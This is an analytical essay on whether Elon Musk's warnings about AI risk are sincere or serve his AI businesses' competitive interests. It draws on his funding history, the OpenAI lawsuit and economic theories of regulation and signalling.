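# Whether Elon Musk's AI risk warnings serve his competitive interests

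## Musk's AI warnings, his AI companies and the accusation

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, has warned since at least 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Since March 2023 he has also controlled an AI company, xAI, whose Grok models compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Critics say he uses the warnings to slow or damage these rivals. His defenders reply that he worried about AI, and spent money to address its risks, years before he had such a company. The dispute is over how much of what he says about AI is explained by his competitive interest, meaning whatever would improve the position of his AI businesses relative to their rivals.

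### What Musk warns of

In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and that the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon never does. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) collects this and several later statements. In 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said that car accidents and faulty drugs harm some people, while AI could harm society as a whole, and he called for regulation and oversight. That September he wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

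Musk still warns about AI, but with more resignation. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026, he said there was some chance that AI would become a threat to humanity's existence and that he could do nothing to stop it, Колиниченко reported in *Маск* (2026) for the Russian news service Vesti. Three months earlier, his advice had been to "enjoy the ride" (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026).

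A danger this large is called an existential risk, meaning that something, here advanced AI, could kill all humans or permanently end their control over their future. People could survive the second outcome, and Musk now expects it if AI keeps improving. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the Isaacson interview, reports his argument that humans cannot stay in charge of machines that think far better and faster than they do. A superintelligence would then treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. So even when Musk sounds hopeful about AI, he may be hoping for a future in which humans have given up control.

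### His stakes in AI

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, at first a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and others. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* that he did so out of concern that Google would develop powerful AI systems and that other billionaires would control them. OpenAI says he donated $38 million before he left its board in 2018, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*. Because donations to a nonprofit buy no shares, Musk had no stake in OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the centre of attention in the industry. In May 2023 he told CNBC that he had been "a huge idiot" about leaving.

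Tesla gave Musk a financial interest in AI before he had a laboratory of his own, though its products did not compete directly with chatbots. Its cars use AI to help with driving, and in 2022 it showed a humanoid robot, Optimus, that relies on similar navigation software. In October 2022 Musk also bought Twitter, which he later renamed X. By his own admission, he overpaid by about $20 billion.

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and announced it on 12 July. He founded it with eleven researchers, and Pastis notes that he had recruited several of the team from competitors, including DeepMind and Microsoft. The company's website listed Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose, but had dropped that status by May 2024. It introduced Grok, a chatbot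 built into X, in November 2023.

xAI's business is to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. (The term moves with the field, so a frontier model of 2023 is nowhere near the frontier in 2026.) Training one takes very large numbers of GPUs, or graphics processing units. Chipmakers first designed these for computer graphics, and they suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. A company that lacks GPUs cannot train a frontier model however good its researchers are, which is why a large order for them is early evidence that the buyer means to compete.

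In December 2023 Musk had the chipmaker Nvidia send X 12,000 GPUs meant for Tesla, which was to receive X's later orders in exchange. xAI then built its own data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, followed by a larger one, Colossus 2. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), xAI's computing capacity, which the industry measures in electrical power, had reached 1.4 gigawatts by mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

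Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The second deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so SpaceX accounts for the mergers as transactions "between entities under common control".

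SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Musk kept control because he holds enough of a class of stock with ten votes a share to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Before the sale he had 85.1% of the votes, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

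The AI business lost billions of dollars before its sales rose sharply. Its 2025 revenue was $3.2 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Morningstar puts its loss at $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, it had revenue of $2.56 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). That was just over half of SpaceX's total revenue and more than its satellite internet service brought in. SpaceX as a whole earned an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, including $2.37 billion from the internet service.

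These sums do not measure how well Grok sells, because the AI segment also includes X and much of its recent growth comes from renting computing capacity to other AI companies. In the second quarter, cloud contracts signed that quarter supplied $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion. The tenants include Google and Anthropic, two of xAI's main rivals. Anthropic took over all the capacity at the first Colossus site in May 2026. Musk had earlier called Anthropic "evil", but when the deal became public he wrote that nobody he met there had "set off my evil detector". His competitive interest is less simple in late 2026 than it was in 2023, because anything that slowed Anthropic down might help Grok but also lose SpaceX a tenant.

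### The accusation

OpenAI's lawyers have made the accusation most bluntly. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's founding nonprofit mission, and the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said in opening remarks quoted by Ostrovsky, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor." OpenAI also attributed the suit to jealousy and to Musk's regret at having walked away. Russell Cohen, a lawyer for Microsoft, which was also a defendant, told the court that Musk changed his mind about OpenAI's nonprofit status only after ChatGPT succeeded.

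These statements come from advocates for companies that stood to lose a great deal. Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and to return roughly $150 billion to the nonprofit. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the institute LawAI, told Ostrovsky that such an order would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI. The jury rejected the suit on 18 May because Musk had waited too long to bring it, which did not require a finding about his motives. Savitt was also talking about a lawsuit over a company's structure, and Musk could have sued to hurt a competitor while still believing his own warnings about AI.

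An older version of the charge concerns the warnings themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI. When his own plans became public in April, commentators said the pause would have given him time to catch up.

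### The defence

In October 2026, Isaacson asked Musk about the apparent contradiction between calling for a pause and training large models himself. According to 虎嗅网, Musk replied that he had never denied the danger. He said the worldwide race would go on whatever any one person did, so he could either watch or take part, and taking part might give him some practical means of steering the technology. He would do this by building models to seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He said a model forced in training to accept contradictory claims as true could go badly wrong, while a curious one would find humanity worth keeping. If he is right about that, a strong xAI makes the world safer, and the company's success also advances the cause he says he serves.

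Musk defends the lawsuit on other grounds. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the court, and he has said that any damages should go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. In that case he would have gained nothing directly from winning, although OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, would still have lost.

The rest of the defence relies on dates. Musk gave his 2014 speech more than eight years before xAI existed, and in 2015 he funded AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute and helped to found OpenAI. Some people with no evident stake in his companies also accept that his fear is real. *马斯克最新访谈*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes him as sincerely wary of AI. It adds that, ironically, he helped to speed up the technology he fears by helping to start OpenAI. The article is one commentator's reading of an interview, so it is weaker evidence than the dates.

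### Timeline

- 2014: Musk tells an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon" with AI.
- 2015: He pays for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute and co-founds OpenAI.
- 2017: He tells US state governors that AI threatens civilization and asks for regulation.
- 2018: He leaves OpenAI's board.
- October and November 2022: Musk buys Twitter; OpenAI releases ChatGPT a month later.
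- March 2023: He incorporates xAI (9 March) and signs the pause letter.
- July 2023: He announces xAI to the public (12 July); Grok follows in November.
- 2024: He sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.
- February and March 2025: xAI and other investors offer $97.4 billion for OpenAI (10 February); xAI acquires X (28 March).
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI (2 February).
- May 2026: xAI announces that Anthropic will take over the first Colossus site (6 May); the jury rejects Musk's suit against OpenAI (18 May).
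- June 2026: SpaceX sells shares to the public (12 June), with Musk in control of the votes.
- October 2026: Musk says xAI will take the name SpaceXSI (4 October) and repeats his warning to Isaacson (20 October).

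## What it means for a warning to be strategic or sincere

The accusation that Musk warns about AI for competitive gain can mean any of four things:

- (a) The warnings benefit his companies.
- (b) He gives them because of that benefit.
- (c) He does not believe them.
- (d) He believes them partly because it suits him.

A warning can benefit the person who gives it without being given for that reason. In a hypothetical case, a toll bridge and a ferry cross the same river, and the ferry earns more whenever the bridge closes. An engineer who owns shares in the ferry company inspects the bridge, finds cracks and reports them, as she would for any bridge. Her warning makes her richer, but she did not give it for the money.

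Now suppose the ferry's owner has seen the same cracks and has believed for years that the bridge will fall, but has kept quiet because he dislikes dealing with officials. Then he buys a second boat, needs more passengers and reports the cracks that week. He speaks because it pays, but he believes what he says, so (b) is true of him and (c) is false. He would be lying only if he thought the bridge was sound. (d) would be true of an owner who hoped for a closure, looked through some blurred photographs of the bridge, spent longest on the worst ones and honestly concluded that it was failing.

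A warning is strategic if the speaker gives it for his own gain and sincere if he believes it, so it can be both. Showing that Musk stood to gain from a warning would not prove that he gave it for that reason, and even if he did, he could still have believed it.

Anyone can check whether a warning served Musk's competitive interests without knowing his motives, by asking what it would do to his businesses and their rivals at the time he gave it. The answer may differ between 2014, 2023 and 2026. Whether he gave the warning because of those interests depends on whether he would have said the same thing at the same time if it had gained him nothing. This can be a matter of degree, since an interest might explain when he spoke, or which company he named, without explaining why he was afraid.

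### How a warning can help a competitor

A firm can get ahead by making its competitors' business more expensive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out, in return for uncertain profits later. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require an initial loss, and it works even if the rivals stay in business, because a rival with higher costs soon produces less, which leaves the firm room to raise prices or take customers. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing its backer almost nothing.

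Many rules raise costs for the companies that back them, but a company can still profit from such a rule. Salop and Scheffman worked out when this happens for a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the rule lets it raise its price, without selling less, by more than the rule adds to its own average cost. To use invented figures, if it can charge $5 more per unit and its average cost rises by $3, it earns $2 more on each unit. The gain is larger when buyers do not cut back much as prices rise.

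xAI was a newcomer in 2023, which makes it a poor match for the dominant firm in that model. But in a later paper, Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that a firm does not necessarily need market power in the classical sense to use such strategies. What it does need is a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, and which rules do so depends on the firm's position.

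Large firms benefit from rules with high fixed costs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that companies with large general-purpose models may lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power that keep new entrants out, because a big company can more easily afford to comply. Its examples include the heads of Google and OpenAI, who had both recently asked for more regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) raises a similar concern that small firms may be unable to afford an expensive approval process for frontier models. A newcomer guided only by commercial interest should therefore oppose such rules.

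A newcomer should prefer rules that apply mainly to the leaders. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which the public and regulators watch dominant companies more closely than small ones. Small companies can enter this market more easily because they can commit more safety violations before their reputations suffer, but the result is a race to the bottom on safety. A newcomer seeking an advantage would therefore want restrictions to start above its own level of capability, as in the 2023 pause letter, which called for a halt only above the level of GPT-4.

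How much a pause would help a latecomer depends on how it catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas (diffusion). Diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the leader halts completely, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, so a six-month halt would narrow the gap without closing it. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

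These figures come from assumed inputs, and Gan writes about countries. But if companies behave similarly, a latecomer gains much more from a pause when it already has the chips to take advantage of it. A large GPU order is therefore relevant to (a), whatever the buyer intended.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits. Under the cooperative strategy, the firm that is behind goes at full speed. The leader may stop and wait for it, and once they are level, they can advance together no faster than safety research does.

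A company that is behind has two reasons to want slower development: it can catch up, and it is less likely to lose everything in a disaster. A company that thinks the danger is negligible has only the first reason, but it can ask for a slowdown in the same words. This result concerns what firms would gain in a simplified market, so it isn't evidence that companies that are behind usually call for slower development.

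Warnings might also help a company by giving it a reputation for safety. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. A researcher who fears AI might also prefer to work for a founder who shares that fear. But customers pay for safer models, and a speech about the dangers of AI does not make Grok safer. A reputation for safety therefore seems a weaker commercial reason for Musk's warnings than the chance to slow his rivals.

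### Bootleggers and Baptists

When a company supports a rule for profit, other people may support it on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this after he joined a US government body in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would remove them.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. Yandle thought businesses were most successful at using rules to limit competition when the public widely shared a concern, because the rules could then appear only to serve the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle noted that economists and legal scholars had since used the theory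 to explain subjects as different as antitrust and NAFTA.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In Yandle's example, though, we can't infer from the bootleggers' support whether the Baptists are honest or whether closing bars on Sundays is a good idea. The two motives also belong to separate groups, whereas Musk could have both. He would then gain from the rules he asks for, and perhaps ask for them partly for that reason, but still believe in them.

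The bootlegger's strategy is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules or officials meant to control it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's explanation of why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Most concern about capture in AI, however, is that companies will be regulated too little. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often accompanied by arguments that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape or harms the national interest. They did not try to measure how much capture takes place. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, whose main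 worries were that AI would go unregulated, that regulation would be weak, and that it would put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use their own safety techniques to influence the law and hold off oversight.

An AI company's owner who asks for stricter rules departs from the industry's usual position, which is some evidence that he is sincere, unless the rules would mainly restrict his rivals. The suspicion now extends beyond Musk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the established companies.

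### What words and actions can reveal

Economists call a statement cheap talk if listeners cannot verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for making it, even if it is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with the opposite extreme, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Musk's speech about summoning the demon was cheap talk in this sense, because nobody in the audience could check a prediction about machines that did not yet exist.

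Cheap talk can still be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything he knows if he and the listener want exactly the same thing, but his words tell the listener nothing if their interests are directly opposed. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between and found that a speaker with somewhat different interests can give only a rough report, which becomes more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

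In an invented example, a danger has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants precautions that match the danger. The speaker wants precautions 0.1 higher, because they also hurt his competitor. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would add 0.1 each time, so the listener cannot trust exact numbers.

The listener can trust a simpler report, in which the speaker says "high" if the danger is above 0.3 and "low" if it is below. The danger averages 0.65 in the upper range and 0.15 in the lower one, so the listener sets precautions at 0.65 after hearing "high" and 0.15 after hearing "low". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between those two levels, so either answer suits him equally. He has no reason to lie, because he does better by saying "high" when the danger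 is above 0.3 and "low" when it is below.

"High" now covers most of the range, so it gives the listener less information than an exact number would, but still some. If the speaker wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the danger, the listener would learn nothing even from this report. For the same reason, a listener who suspects that Musk has an interest in AI regulation should treat his warnings as less precise, but not assume they are uninformative.

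Actions can reveal more than words if they are costly signals, meaning that they would not be worth taking for someone who did not hold the belief. The cost must be greater for people who lack the belief than for those who hold it, so a high cost alone is not enough. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In its example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2, and education costs the less productive worker twice as much, in effort as well as money.

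Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on education and would keep only 0.5, so he skips it and takes 1. The more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can now tell them apart, even though the education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

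A $10 million gift to AI safety research costs a believer and a cynic the same amount, so it helps tell them apart only if the cynic gets less in return. The believer values the research itself, but a cynic might be happy to pay for the publicity or for access to good researchers. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice that brought nothing a cynic could want.

Neither kind of evidence easily identifies (d), because a person who has persuaded himself will speak honestly and may make real sacrifices. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments on how people's wishes affect their conclusions. Kunda argues that people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one, but that they search selectively without noticing. For example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically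 may remember more of their past successes than of their failures.

Kunda noted that critics in the 1970s had explained many such results by people's existing beliefs, without appealing to their wishes. But she thought there was considerable evidence that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want. Reaching a desired conclusion should be easiest where the evidence supports several, as it does on the long-term future of AI.

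If Musk reasons this way, this is more likely to affect his solution than his fear. The owner of an AI company does not obviously benefit from believing that AI may kill everyone. He benefits much more from believing what Musk told Isaacson in his defence, that building his own models is a way to make AI safer.

### Four tests

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about Musk's record.

**Did the concern come before the interest?** A commercial interest cannot explain a belief that came before it. An early concern is therefore good evidence against the idea that Musk invented his fear, or talked himself into it, to help xAI. It is weaker evidence about his reasons for any later warning, because someone can hold a belief for years before it becomes profitable to voice it, as the ferry's owner did with the cracks. This test must also include Musk's earlier interests in AI, including his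 investment in DeepMind and his stake in Tesla.

One test of sincerity is whether Musk lost anything by giving the warning, such as money, a business opportunity or a useful friendship. A loss is evidence that he meant it only if someone who did not believe the warning would have refused to accept the same loss, given everything Musk got in return.

Salop and Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a rule that burdens both itself and its rivals, so the best evidence of Musk's sincerity would be support for a rule that burdens xAI at least as much as its rivals. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, is one case to examine. His conduct under rules that already apply to him also matters, because someone who expects a bill to fail risks little by supporting it.

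Refusing to stop alone does not show that Musk is insincere. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. When the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Hassabis took a similar position in January 2026, when he said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Musk could hold the same view, so a fair test of his sincerity is whether he would accept a restriction that applied to everyone.

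One way to test whether Musk's interests explain his warnings is to see whether the warnings change when his interests do. A company that is behind can gain from a general slowdown, while one that is ahead may lose its lead. If Musk called for caution only when he was behind, either deliberate calculation or motivated reasoning could explain it. Neither would be a good explanation if he kept calling for caution after it worked against his interests. He might also have honestly changed his mind because of new evidence about AI, so it helps to compare him with people who saw the same evidence but did not share his interests.

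We can learn a good deal from these tests about whether Musk believes his warnings, but less about why he gives any particular one. Someone who has held a belief consistently for years, even to their own disadvantage, can still choose a convenient moment to express it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is about equally likely either way has a ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds.

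Each row of the table starts from a 50% chance that Musk believes his warnings. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| What he does | Probability if he believes the warnings | Probability if he does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he believes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about AI while his own lab is behind | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Gives the same warning before he has a lab | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
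| Backs a rule that costs his lab more than its rivals | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Declines to back such a rule | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

A warning from the owner of a lab that is behind raises the chance that he believes it by only three percentage points, because a believer would probably give it, but so would someone who wanted to slow his rivals. Defenders therefore cannot prove much by quoting such a warning, nor can critics by pointing out that it was convenient. The same warning is much stronger evidence of belief in the second row, where someone who did not believe it would have had less reason to give it.

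Repeating the warning does not add much either, because the repetitions are not independent evidence. Once a public figure is known for a position, he is likely to repeat it whether he believes it or not, so after the first few warnings the ratio for each new one is close to 1. If ten such warnings were independent, they would raise the chance from 50% to 76%.

The last two rows also differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. Supporting a rule that puts the supporter at a disadvantage would be strong evidence of belief, because few people without the belief would do it. Declining to support one is only mild evidence against belief, because many sincere people also dislike such rules. Different numbers would change the results, and readers who disagree with these can substitute their own. The example deals only with (c). Assessing (b) would require estimating how likely people who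 believed the warnings were to take each action with and without the commercial benefit.

### When motive matters

Even if all this evidence showed that Musk gave his warnings only to damage OpenAI, the warnings could still be true. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. If a ferry owner reports cracks in a nearby bridge, inspecting the bridge will show whether they are dangerous, even though the owner would profit from its closure. Whether advanced AI could destroy humanity depends on what such systems will be able to do and whether people can control them, and Musk's motives have no bearing on either.

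The same mistake can work in Musk's favour if people assume that being sincere would make him right. He could be entirely sincere and still be wrong, since people can honestly fear things that will never happen.

Musk's motives matter when people have to take his word for something. Outsiders can examine a general argument about AI risk for themselves, but they cannot easily check what he says about safety testing inside xAI or about what he saw at OpenAI before he left its board. His commercial interest is a good reason to ask for other evidence of such claims, because even if he is not lying, he may leave out whatever does not help him. It is also a reason to read his proposals closely, since a sound warning may come with a badly designed rule, such as one that restricts every large laboratory except his own.

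Musk's motive also helps predict what he would do with power. If he warned about AI only to gain an advantage, he would probably drop precautions at xAI whenever they slowed the company down. If he is sincere, he should be willing to accept some losses for safety. Motivated reasoning would make him harder to predict. He might sincerely fear powerful AI in anyone else's hands and therefore feel justified in building it faster himself.

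## Whether his concern came before his commercial interest

Musk's defenders say he worried about AI long before he could profit from saying so. Their best argument has three premises:

1. By the end of 2015, Musk had warned about AI and spent money on making it safer.
2. He did not yet have an AI business that the warnings could help.
3. People rarely pay to keep up a pretence that brings them nothing in return.

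If all three are true, his concern was probably real in 2015, whatever his reasons for later warnings.

### DeepMind, Larry Page and Barack Obama

Musk's worry seems to go back to about 2012, when DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis visited SpaceX. As Metz, Weise and colleagues recount in *Ego, fear and money* (2023), Musk told him he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. According to *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography, Musk was silent for almost a minute before deciding that Hassabis might be right. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

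Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, so he probably had a special reason to invest in DeepMind. But an investor who only expected AI to make money would have bought the same shares, and Musk profited when Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. His reaction to the sale is better evidence of concern. He tried to arrange financing to stop it, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which summarizes Isaacson's book. A shareholder who cared only about his return would have welcomed Google's money, although Musk may also have wanted DeepMind for himself.

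Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was a close friend of Musk, who often stayed at his house. They argued about AI at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley. Page said that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

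The quarrel has sources other than Musk. Metz and colleagues, who date the party to July 2015, spoke to two people who were there. Isaacson puts the argument at Musk's 2013 party, so either one account has the wrong year or the two men argued at both. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also supports Musk's account of what Page believed. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes Page as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, because his institute received Musk's 2015 donation.

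Page's friendship was valuable to Musk. In 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity (Fortune, 2023). Losing a friend like that over AI would be a sacrifice. But Fortune attributes the final break to Musk's hiring of Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI scientists, for OpenAI, so Musk may have lost the friendship by competing with Page rather than by warning him.

Musk also had a long-running private argument about AI with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) revealed a dinner connected with the argument, but neither man would discuss the evening in detail. If Musk had been pretending to worry for publicity, he would have had little reason to keep quiet about the dinner.

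Another of his stories has less support. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 because he "just wanted to warn him about AI". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked whether anyone except Musk had said that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk told the story in his own lawsuit, so without a second witness it adds little to the case for his sincerity, though Savitt's question does not show that he invented it. The first premise does not depend on this story, because his 2014 speech and 2015 donation are both public.

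### The $10 million for safety research

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Its signers included DeepMind's founders and AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the 2015 letter did not ask anyone to slow down, so Musk could not have used it to hold back a rival.

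Musk responded by giving FLI $10 million for such research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them (reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). He had other reasons besides the letter. He was already an adviser to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had just attended an FLI conference on AI, according to CSER (2015). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had also partly motivated him, according to *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a forum post seeking applicants.

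FLI chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,186,000 toward this total, so Musk's share was close to $6 million. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of his gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

Three of the projects were about how AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams planned to work on the economic effects of AI, systems that explain their decisions, and systems that notice when they are failing in an unfamiliar situation. FLI also set aside $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and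 Cambridge, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

These grants gave Musk no shares or products, but they brought him publicity and goodwill among AI researchers less than a year before he started recruiting some of them for OpenAI. A purely self-interested person might have funded the grants for those benefits, but some of the publicity was bad. Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, and a businessman who only wanted to look generous could have chosen a less ridiculed cause.

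Critics can also object that $10 million is very little for a billionaire. To someone with $10 billion, it is like $100 to someone with $100,000. But the field was small too. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) claimed that a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, was enough to make Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of superhuman AI. Musk's gift therefore did a lot for AI safety research while costing him little. It is good evidence that he cared about the problem, but it doesn't show how much he would have given up to solve it.

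### How much he gave OpenAI

Musk gave more to OpenAI than to FLI, but there are four very different figures for how much:

- Up to $1 billion is what he pledged. In November 2015 he told Brockman by email that OpenAI should announce a $1 billion commitment and that he would cover whatever others did not.
- About $38 million is what he gave, by his own testimony. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says this was made up of quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices.
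- The figure of $44.8 million comes from the second amended complaint in his lawsuit, according to *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition*. It is consistent with OpenAI's statement, which appears in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), that he gave less than $45 million.
- About $100 million is what he claimed in a 2023 post on X. He admitted in his deposition that this was a mistake. At trial he said that his contributions did exceed $100 million if they included intangible ones such as his reputation, Ruwitch (2026) reported.

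The $100 million figure therefore includes the value Musk puts on things other than money. Rent does not explain the gap between $38 million and $44.8 million, because the lower figure already includes it. By either of those figures, Musk paid less than 5% of his pledge, but he was still OpenAI's most important early donor. His lawyers say the $38 million was about 60% of its early seed funding, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI says it raised more than $90 million from others while it was a nonprofit, which would make his share about a third of the total. Both claims could be right if the other donors mostly gave later.

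The pledge is weak evidence of concern. In the same email, Musk argued that OpenAI needed a number much larger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He insisted that the commitment was real, but he was also choosing a figure that would impress people, and announcing it cost him no money.

The money he actually paid is better evidence, although some of it also benefited him. Musk had leased OpenAI's building, which his brain-implant company, Neuralink, also used. At trial, he agreed that he was liable for the entire lease but said he would otherwise have found another tenant, according to TechRadar's *Without me OpenAI wouldn't exist, says Elon Musk*. Associated Press' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) reported that he also faced questions about tax deductions for his donations.

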